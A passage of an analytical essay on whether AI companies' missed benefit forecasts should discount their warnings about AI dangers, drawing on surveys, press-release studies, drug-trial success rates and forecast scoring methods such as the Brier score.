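| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
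| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The direction of the misses matters more than their size, because people who exaggerate should forecast too much. These forecasters expected disaster, but their forecasts were too low on five of the seven measures, two of them only slightly. They also underestimated one of the dangers, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, which it did.

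AI companies' record of building capable systems supports their warnings about what AI could do more than their missed forecasts about cures undermine them. A cure has to get through trials, regulators and manufacturing before it helps a patient, but a model that is good at hacking can do harm as soon as someone misuses it. When fusion programs missed their dates, there was no reactor to fear, but AI companies have missed dates for benefits while building systems that are in several respects more capable than forecasters expected.

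The volunteers were mostly junior researchers and enthusiasts, so their accuracy is little evidence of how accurate company executives are. In a period of very fast progress, even an exaggerator's capability forecasts would often come true. Correctly forecasting a test score is also much weaker than showing that AI will escape human control, which needs further arguments about what goals such systems would have and whether anyone could stop them.

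In 2016, Hinton expected AI to take over radiologists' work too soon. A 2024 New Republic essay by a trainee radiologist set that failed forecast beside Hinton's new reputation as an alarmist. His warnings also depend on how soon AI will overtake people, so the missed date is a fair reason to doubt his timing. It gives little reason to doubt his honesty, since he has admitted the mistake and gained nothing obvious from it.

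### What the public thinks

Half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% are more excited than concerned, according to Pew figures cited by The Next Web. In 2021, 37% were more concerned. Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and prominent scientists signed public warnings, and the figure has stayed close to 50% in Pew's surveys since. Pew also reported in 2026 that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and AP-NORC found the same in October.

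Gioino reports two other surveys. In Gallup's, nearly half of adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, a sharp rise from a year earlier, and trust in how businesses use AI fell after two years of gains. In Quinnipiac's, more than three quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

Worry about AI held steady or grew as the promised dates passed, while trust in the companies fell. If missed promises were leading people to discount warnings, worry should have eased. The pattern is what one would expect if people see AI companies as promoters, because they would discount the promises but keep worrying about what the companies weren't telling them. People who saw the companies as exaggerators would discount both the promises and the dangers. Amodei himself describes the public as suspecting that companies are "cooking up some new way to screw them over", which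 fits people who think they are dealing with promoters.

A simpler explanation, though, is that many people may worry about their jobs, electricity bills and children without having heard a company's warnings or promises. The surveys cover AI in general, so they cannot show how much Amodei's or Altman's statements changed anyone's beliefs. The worry was also shallow at the end of 2025, when fewer than 1% of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

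Baker's theory that warnings caused the hostility fits the timing of events in 2023. But the first chatbot that most people had used arrived in the same months, along with news stories about cheating students and threatened jobs, so the timing does not reveal whether the warnings, the chatbot or the news stories frightened people.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Experiments show that warnings about AI can change people's views, at least for an hour. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. Most packets explained AI neutrally, either with or without describing it in human terms such as thinking or deciding. One packet contained published articles about catastrophic risks. The final sample was 815 people who had passed a reading test, 97 of whom had read the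 articles on catastrophic risks.

Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, safety testing or AI's effect on society. The articles on catastrophe shifted views substantially, but the researchers had included them only to check that their method could detect a change. People answered the second set of questions right after reading, so the shift may not have lasted. The researchers did not vary who gave the warning or what that speaker had promised before.

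The earlier experiment with ten videos about AI tested hype, and Hou and colleagues tested warnings. Neither study showed participants a promise, then its failure, and then a warning from the same speaker about something else.

An experiment could test the whole chain with an invented AI company, so that participants would not be judging Anthropic or OpenAI on opinions they already held. Participants would read that the company had promised two years ago to halve the time needed to diagnose a certain disease. Half would learn that it had kept the promise, and half that it had missed the date. All would then read the company's warning that its newest model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Half of each group would also see an advertisement for the company's own safety product, and the other half would read that the company had decided to stop selling the model. Researchers would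 ask participants how probable they thought the danger was before and after the warning, and use the answers to calculate the warning's likelihood ratio for each of the four groups.

If people reason roughly as the model of promoters and exaggerators implies, the broken promise should weaken the warning when the company profits from alarm, but much less, or not at all, when the company gives up sales. If it weakened both warnings equally, people would be following a general rule that a speaker who was wrong once will be wrong again, and the worry about AI promises would be more justified.

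The study would need more than 3,100 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 390 people in each to detect a difference that size, but this study would be looking for a difference between two differences, which takes about 780 people in each of four groups. A further group could read a leaked memo in which managers admitted that they had never believed the date they gave. Another could hear a safety assurance instead of the warning, and a broken promise should weaken that assurance in either case.

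People in such a study would learn of the promise and its failure within minutes, whereas real promises take years to fail. Researchers could partly make up for this by questioning the same people repeatedly as real target dates pass. One such date, Hassabis's new target for putting an AI-designed drug into trials, falls at the end of this month.

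## Why benefit forecasts run high and how to calibrate them

Delays like the one to Hassabis's date for an AI-designed drug are far better known than early finishes, partly because nobody writes critical articles about programs that finish early. But the forecasts that reach the public would tend to run high even if every forecaster were honest. Funders favour the most hopeful forecasts, press offices and journalists drop the qualifications, and listeners treat a technical achievement as if it were already a benefit. Hardly anyone checks the forecasts against the results, so the errors repeat.

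### The highest forecast wins

Suppose ten programs compete for one budget, and each would deliver 100 units of benefit. Each team forecasts honestly, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 units, so one team might forecast 85 and another 110. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 146. If the funder backs that program, the public will be promised, on average, about 46 units more than the program delivers, even though the team did not exaggerate.

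The gap widens as more applicants compete. The highest of three forecasts averages about 125, and the highest of a hundred averages about 175. A fashionable field will therefore tend to have more extravagant winning forecasts, even if its applicants exaggerate no more than others.

Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. It also affects companies that run careful experiments. Meta tests changes on randomly chosen users, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the changes Meta picks for launch tend to look better in the tests than they are.

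Applicants for research money also have reasons to raise their forecasts. Trinh and Turner note that some medical researchers must fund part or all of their salary from grants, and that universities count grant money when deciding who gets a permanent post. In 1980 the *New York Times* told readers not to expect immediate miracles from interferons, proteins that researchers were testing against cancer. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Great Expectations* (2010), researchers complained that such public doubts would make funding harder to get.

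Funders sometimes demand optimistic forecasts. *The commercialization of university-based research* (Caulfield and Ogbogu, 2015) describes Canadian funders who expected applicants to show how their work would help the economy. In 2010, Canada's universities together made only $2.1 million from their intellectual property after the direct costs of managing it, so an applicant who forecast that result accurately would have looked unambitious.

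### Pulling a forecast towards its class

A funder can correct for the optimizer's curse by pulling each forecast towards the average of its *reference class*, a set of similar past projects whose results give a starting estimate for a new one. Let *F* be the forecast and *m* the average benefit that past projects in the class delivered. Let *s* be the standard deviation of those true benefits, and *e* the standard deviation of the forecasting errors. Then

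corrected forecast = *m* + *w* × (*F* − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If the class average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20 for true benefits and 30 for errors, then *w* is 400/1,300, or about 0.31. A forecast of 146 becomes 100 + 0.31 × 46, or about 114. The corrected figure stays above 100 because the programs differ in quality, so a high forecast is some evidence of a better program. If all the programs were identical, *s* would be zero and the formula would return 100 for any forecast.

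The funder can apply the formula without knowing how many programs competed. When true benefits vary by 20, the highest of ten forecasts averages about 155. The formula lowers 155 to 117, which is the benefit such winners deliver on average.

The formula corrects random error but not consistent overestimation. If forecasts for past projects in the class exceeded actual benefits by an average of 30 units, the funder should subtract 30 before applying the formula. This lowers the forecast from 146 to 116 and the corrected figure to about 105.

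Strong evidence makes the correction small. In 2020 American regulators asked for Covid-19 vaccines that were at least 50% effective, a sensible hope given the mixed record of earlier vaccines. Once large trials had measured effectiveness of about 95%, *e* was small and there was little reason to lower the figure.

The correction can also change which program wins. Suppose a team with a poor forecasting record (errors of 60) promises 146, and a team with a good record (errors of 10) promises 130. The corrected forecasts are about 105 and 124, so the team that promised less should get the money. If all the teams have equally large errors, the correction leaves their order unchanged. A funder could then skip the correction when choosing a program, but not when telling a legislature what the program will achieve. *Valuing Winners* makes a related point, that the best correction depends on the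 decision-maker's objective.

The hard part is choosing the reference class. Meta runs so many experiments that Mudd and colleagues could estimate the spread of true effects from the company's own data. A science ministry may have only a dozen comparable projects, and each project's leaders will argue that theirs is unlike the others. Britain's transport ministry dealt with this argument by defining the classes in advance. Under guidance from 2004, railway planners had to add 40% to their own cost estimate for a 50% chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance.

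### Hedges that vanish before the headline

A forecast can start out with careful caveats and lose them as other people repeat it. The best evidence for this comes from health research and concerns claims about findings, not forecasts, but both reach the newspapers in much the same way.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each one with the journal article it described and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the article, for example by saying that wine causes a disease when the researchers had found only that wine drinkers had it more often. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in a paper of the same title, repeated the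 study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Kind of exaggeration | Year of press releases | Releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after such a release | News stories that exaggerated after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
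| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal results applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The result for advice did not replicate, probably because advice is hard to code. Press officers sometimes add a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate, which the researchers had to count as exaggeration. The other two results were almost the same both times. Journalists mostly exaggerated when the university had already done so.

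Neither British study clearly showed that exaggeration won more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of press releases with exaggerated causal claims made the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Exaggeration may therefore bring a small advantage, which a press officer might think worth having.

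Some hedges disappear before the press office sees the paper. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 2020) report that about 40% of 168 journal articles based on correlations made causal claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which introduces software for scoring how far a paper's claims go beyond its evidence, cites research showing that hedging has become less common in academic writing.

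Chatbots now add another source of exaggeration. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. Most of the models stated the results more broadly than the scientists had, even when prompted to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Companies have since replaced these models, so the figures may no longer apply.

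### Trials of a fix

The Cardiff researchers behind the British studies also tried to change what press offices wrote. In *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), nine press offices sent them 312 press releases just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to get suggested wording that matched its claims to the evidence, a suggested sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or only a trivial change of synonym. Press officers were free to ignore the suggestions.

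News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the claims and 52% when they had not. The gain was small partly because many offices in the comparison group had begun writing carefully on their own. The corrections did not reduce coverage, as 55% of press releases reached the news in each group. Only about 20% of news stories repeated an explicit caveat when the press release had one, and no stories included a caveat when the press release had none.

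Publicity may have helped more than the suggestions did. Overstated causal claims fell from 28% of press releases in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, just after the first study appeared. Bratton and colleagues warn that the 2014 rate may have been unusually high, since the rate in 2011 was 19%.

If four stories in five drop a separate caveat, the claim itself has to include the qualification. "A 15% chance of a working reactor by 2040" is harder to shorten misleadingly than "a working reactor by 2040" followed by a paragraph of conditions. The 1976 fusion plan stated its conditions carefully, but Congress kept the date and dropped the conditions. A forecaster can account for a condition in the probability. If there is a 25% chance that the legislature will provide the full budget, a 60% chance of success with it and almost none without it, the published probability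 should be 0.25 × 0.6, or about 15%.

A forecast also needs a *resolution rule*, which states in advance what will count as success and who will decide. Albergaria, Russo and colleagues (2025) recall in *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* that leading NASA scientists promised in 2015 to find strong indications of alien life within a decade. In 2023 astronomers reported that the distant planet K2-18b might have a gas that on Earth is a sign of life. The signal was so weak that chance could easily have produced it, but the BBC called it "tantalising". Without a resolution rule, the NASA scientists could claim that this fulfilled their promise and critics could deny it.

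Albergaria and colleagues found speculation and promises more often in press releases and news stories than in the scientific papers they described, though outright promises of finding life were rare. Some astrobiologists have proposed a numerical confidence scale for claims to have detected life, but others fear the public would misread it.

### From a capability to a benefit

AI companies often announce that a system can do something, and listeners take this to mean that people will soon benefit from it. The gap between capability and benefit is unusually easy to see in drug development, because the industry records how many drug candidates pass each stage.

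In Phase I, researchers first give a drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check safety and dose. In Phase II they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and in Phase III to hundreds or thousands to compare it with the alternatives. The company then applies for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. For drugs that small companies developed with AI, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% passed Phase I, that they passed Phase II at about the same rate as comparable drugs, and that there are too few Phase III results to judge. The right-hand column therefore uses the general rates after Phase I.

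| Stage | All drugs, 2014–2023 | AI-designed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 75% |
| Phase II | 28% | 28% |
| Phase III | 55% | 55% |
| Approval | 92% | 92% |
| All four stages | 6.7% | 10.6% |

On these figures, an AI-designed drug entering its first trial has about a one in nine chance of approval, compared with one in fifteen for an ordinary drug. Even if AI made every drug pass Phase I, the chance would rise only to 14%. Doubling the Phase II success rate would double the chance of approval, but nobody has shown that AI can do that. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that this is because the two phases test different things. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen biological target helps patients, and a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target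 will fail.

The most quoted figures are more favourable. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I and 4 of 10 in Phase II. At those rates, the chance of approval would be about 18%. But if the true Phase II rate were 28%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about 30% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence of an improvement. Forecasters should adjust a rate based on ten drugs a long way towards its class average, as they would any other noisy forecast.

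AI-designed drugs do better in Phase I than today's ordinary drugs, but about as well as ordinary drugs did twenty years ago. Norstella reports that more than 75% of all drugs passed Phase I in 2006–08, but fewer than 40% in the most recent years. Today's drugs are still the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to use AI.

Rates from 2014 to 2023 may be a poor guide to drugs designed with the AI of 2026, since the drugs now finishing Phase II came from much weaker systems. But according to *Six decades of evidence*, clinical failure rates have stayed between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s, even as researchers gained gene cloning, computer modelling and the human genome. The sensible response is to raise the estimate for whichever stage AI has a reason to improve, and to say by how much.

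Approved drugs can also fall short of forecasts. The nearest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, and US regulators should decide on it in mid-March 2027. It beat an older drug, Sotyktu, in a direct trial. Sotyktu went on sale in 2022 with forecasts of huge sales but earned only $291 million last year, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If an approved drug has an even chance (an invented figure) of reaching most of the patients it could help, the 10.6% falls to about 5%.

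Zasocitinib also shows why forecasts about AI drugs need rules for deciding whether they came true. Its discoverers used both physics simulations and machine learning, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered. If regulators approve zasocitinib in March, people will disagree about whether it is the first AI drug.

A field can be likely to produce an approved drug even when each drug in trials is unlikely to succeed. With 21 drugs in trials, each with an independent 10.6% chance of approval, the chance that at least one wins approval is about 90%. A company could then correctly say that an AI-designed drug will almost certainly reach patients, though not that any particular drug will.

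A promise about several diseases, such as Amodei's in November about four, comes true only if every part does. If each of the four had a generous 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. They are not fully independent, since one very powerful AI might help with all of them, so at 50% each the chance of all four would be somewhere between 6% and 50%. Anyone who thinks the whole forecast is likely must therefore think each part is at least as likely.

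Time adds up across stages just as the odds multiply. Trials took longer in 2025 and the gaps between them grew by three months, as IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports. A system that designs a molecule in a week instead of a year saves about a year of a process that can take up to 15, the figure in Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

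### Keeping score

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose a program sets ten goals, gives each a 90% chance and meets three. The three successes contribute 0.01 each and the seven failures 0.81 each, for a score of 5.7 / 10, or 0.57. If the program had given each goal a 30% chance, the successes would contribute 0.49 each and the failures 0.09 each, for a score of 0.21. A forecaster who could tell the goals apart, and gave 80% to the three that succeeded and 10% to the others, would do better still, with a score of about 0.02.

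Managers get the best expected score by forecasting the probability they actually believe. A manager who thinks a goal has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 from saying 30%, the lowest possible, and 0.57 from saying 90%. But managers can also improve their scores by choosing easy goals, so a comparison is fair only if everyone forecasts the same goals or equally hard ones. Goals within a program also tend to fail together, for instance after a budget cut, so ten missed goals may amount to only two or three independent mistakes.

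Some institutions already do something like this. Since 2009 NASA has generally budgeted its large projects at a level that its analysts think gives them a 70% chance of finishing on time and within cost. Congress's auditors review those projects every year. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which has forecast Britain's public finances since 2010, regularly publishes a comparison of its forecasts with what happened.

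In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low. But forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could have been chance.

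Prieto doubted that some of these measures had much to do with AI progress, and most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. Still, the forecasts for test scores erred in the opposite direction from the forecasts for the other measures, so a single judgement of forecasters' optimism would have hidden both errors. A scorecard for AI companies should likewise rate capabilities and benefits separately.

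### How climate scientists checked their projections

Forecasts are harder to score when they depend on conditions that nobody controls. Climate scientists have a good method for this. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with measurements up to the end of 2017. NASA reports that ten closely matched the observed warming. Four projected too much warming and three too little, according to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics.

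A projection can be wrong because the model misrepresents the climate or because it uses the wrong carbon dioxide emissions. Hausfather and his colleagues therefore also calculated how much warming each model projected per unit of *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model projects 1 degree of warming from 2 units of forcing, but people emit less than assumed, so forcing rises by only 1.6 units and the planet warms by 0.8 degrees. The projection was too high, but the model was right about the warming per unit of forcing, which was half a degree in both cases. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, according to the summary of *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, 2020).

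Auditors could judge conditional benefit forecasts in the same way. For fusion, they could have compared physicists' actual progress per dollar with the progress per dollar in the plan. That would have separated Congress's failure to fund the plan from the physicists' own errors.

The climate check is an imperfect guide to judging benefit forecasts. All 17 projections were tested against the same few decades of warming, so the tests were not independent. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, called the accuracy of one projection from 1972 somewhat fortuitous. Global temperature also follows well-understood physics, while a new reactor or drug may fail for a reason nobody has thought of. But climate scientists had published their models and assumptions, so anyone could check them decades later, and few benefit forecasts are documented that thoroughly.

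### Would honest programs lose?

A program that publishes a 30% chance of success may lose its funding to one that promises success. The interferon researchers feared something like this. There is evidence that careful press releases get as much coverage as bold ones, but legislators do not award money based on coverage. If the funder corrects forecasts for the results of similar projects and for the team's record, the bold program loses most of its advantage, and the team with the better record gains one. This works only if the funder corrects every program's forecasts.

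Some researchers also think that promises are necessary to build support for a new field, a view that Trinh and Turner describe but do not share. Kennedy's Moon speech is a good argument for bold goals, but a goal is different from a forecast, and a leader can state both. "We are going to try to halve cancer deaths by 2047, and we think the chance is about one in three" still gives laboratories a target. It would probably inspire fewer people than a plain promise, which is a real drawback, but it also protects the credibility of the next appeal for money if the attempt fails.

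Understated forecasts can mislead as badly as overstated ones. A program that gives ten goals a 10% chance each and then meets seven has a Brier score of 0.57, as bad as that of a program that gave each goal a 90% chance and met three. Patients may refuse a treatment, or a government may cancel a useful program, because someone understated its prospects. Agencies that expect punishment for every miss will learn to promise only what they have nearly finished. If a program gives each of its goals a 70% chance and meets them all, its funder should worry, because some should have failed.

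### Who would have to change the rules

Scientists cannot fix this alone, because they compete under rules that other people set. Grant agencies and legislatures have the most power. They could require a probability, a reference class and a resolution rule in every large proposal, and publish the scores once the forecast dates pass. Caulfield and Ogbogu suggest having independent reviewers test claims about commercial returns. Universities could rely less on grant totals when they promote people, and Trinh and Turner would instead give credit for shared data, transparent reporting and public engagement. Press offices can adopt written standards, such as the Japanese *Press release guide for genomic research and medicine*, developed with members of the public.

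The people who publish the forecast should not depend on the program for their jobs. Britain created its budget forecaster partly because ministers had a motive to be optimistic about the government's finances. Similarly, Congress separated the regulation of nuclear reactors from their promotion.

AI companies raise most of their money from investors, so grant rules would have little effect on them. Securities regulators could ask a company that makes a medical forecast in a share offering to state how likely the forecast is and what it depends on. Large customers and the governments that consult these companies could ask for the same. A company could also publish a list of its past forecasts, scored for accuracy, on its own, which would put pressure on its rivals to explain why they had none.

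### One method for benefits and dangers

An institution that forecasts both benefits and dangers should use the same method for each, counting the obstacles between a capability and its outcome. A drug's benefit depends on trials, approval and adoption. The harm from a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus depends on whether people with bad intentions can get past the safeguards and do the laboratory work, and whether public health officials can contain the result. An institution that counts the obstacles in only one forecast inflates the other.

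In both chains, many unlikely attempts can make at least one success likely. Just as 21 unlikely drugs make one approval likely, a hundred independent attempts at an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Dismissing a danger because each attempt would probably fail is a mistake that drug companies learned long ago not to make about their own products.

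Scoring forecasts of both benefits and incidents would also help listeners judge the speaker. They cannot tell from one broken promise whether a company is a promoter or an exaggerator, but they could from twenty scored forecasts of each kind. Benefits below forecast would suggest a promoter if incidents were above forecast, and an exaggerator if incidents were also below it.

Forecasters can use the same method for benefits and dangers even though the two call for action at different probabilities. A 5% chance of a cure by 2035 is no reason to tell patients to wait for it, but a 5% chance of a catastrophe by then is a reason to spend a great deal on preventing it. That difference belongs in the decision about what to do. If forecasters round dangers up to be safe, listeners can no longer tell how likely the danger is, and the forecasters will score badly on accuracy and seem to have exaggerated.

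Unlike most promises, a warning may lead people to prevent the outcome it forecasts. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack would seem too gloomy if the warning led companies to tighten their safeguards and no attack came. Climate scientists faced the same problem with emissions. Forecasters can handle it as they did, by publishing the chance of harm with and without the safeguards and later scoring the forecast whose condition came true. The other forecast stays unscored, so evidence about a forecaster's warnings will build up more slowly than evidence about their promises.
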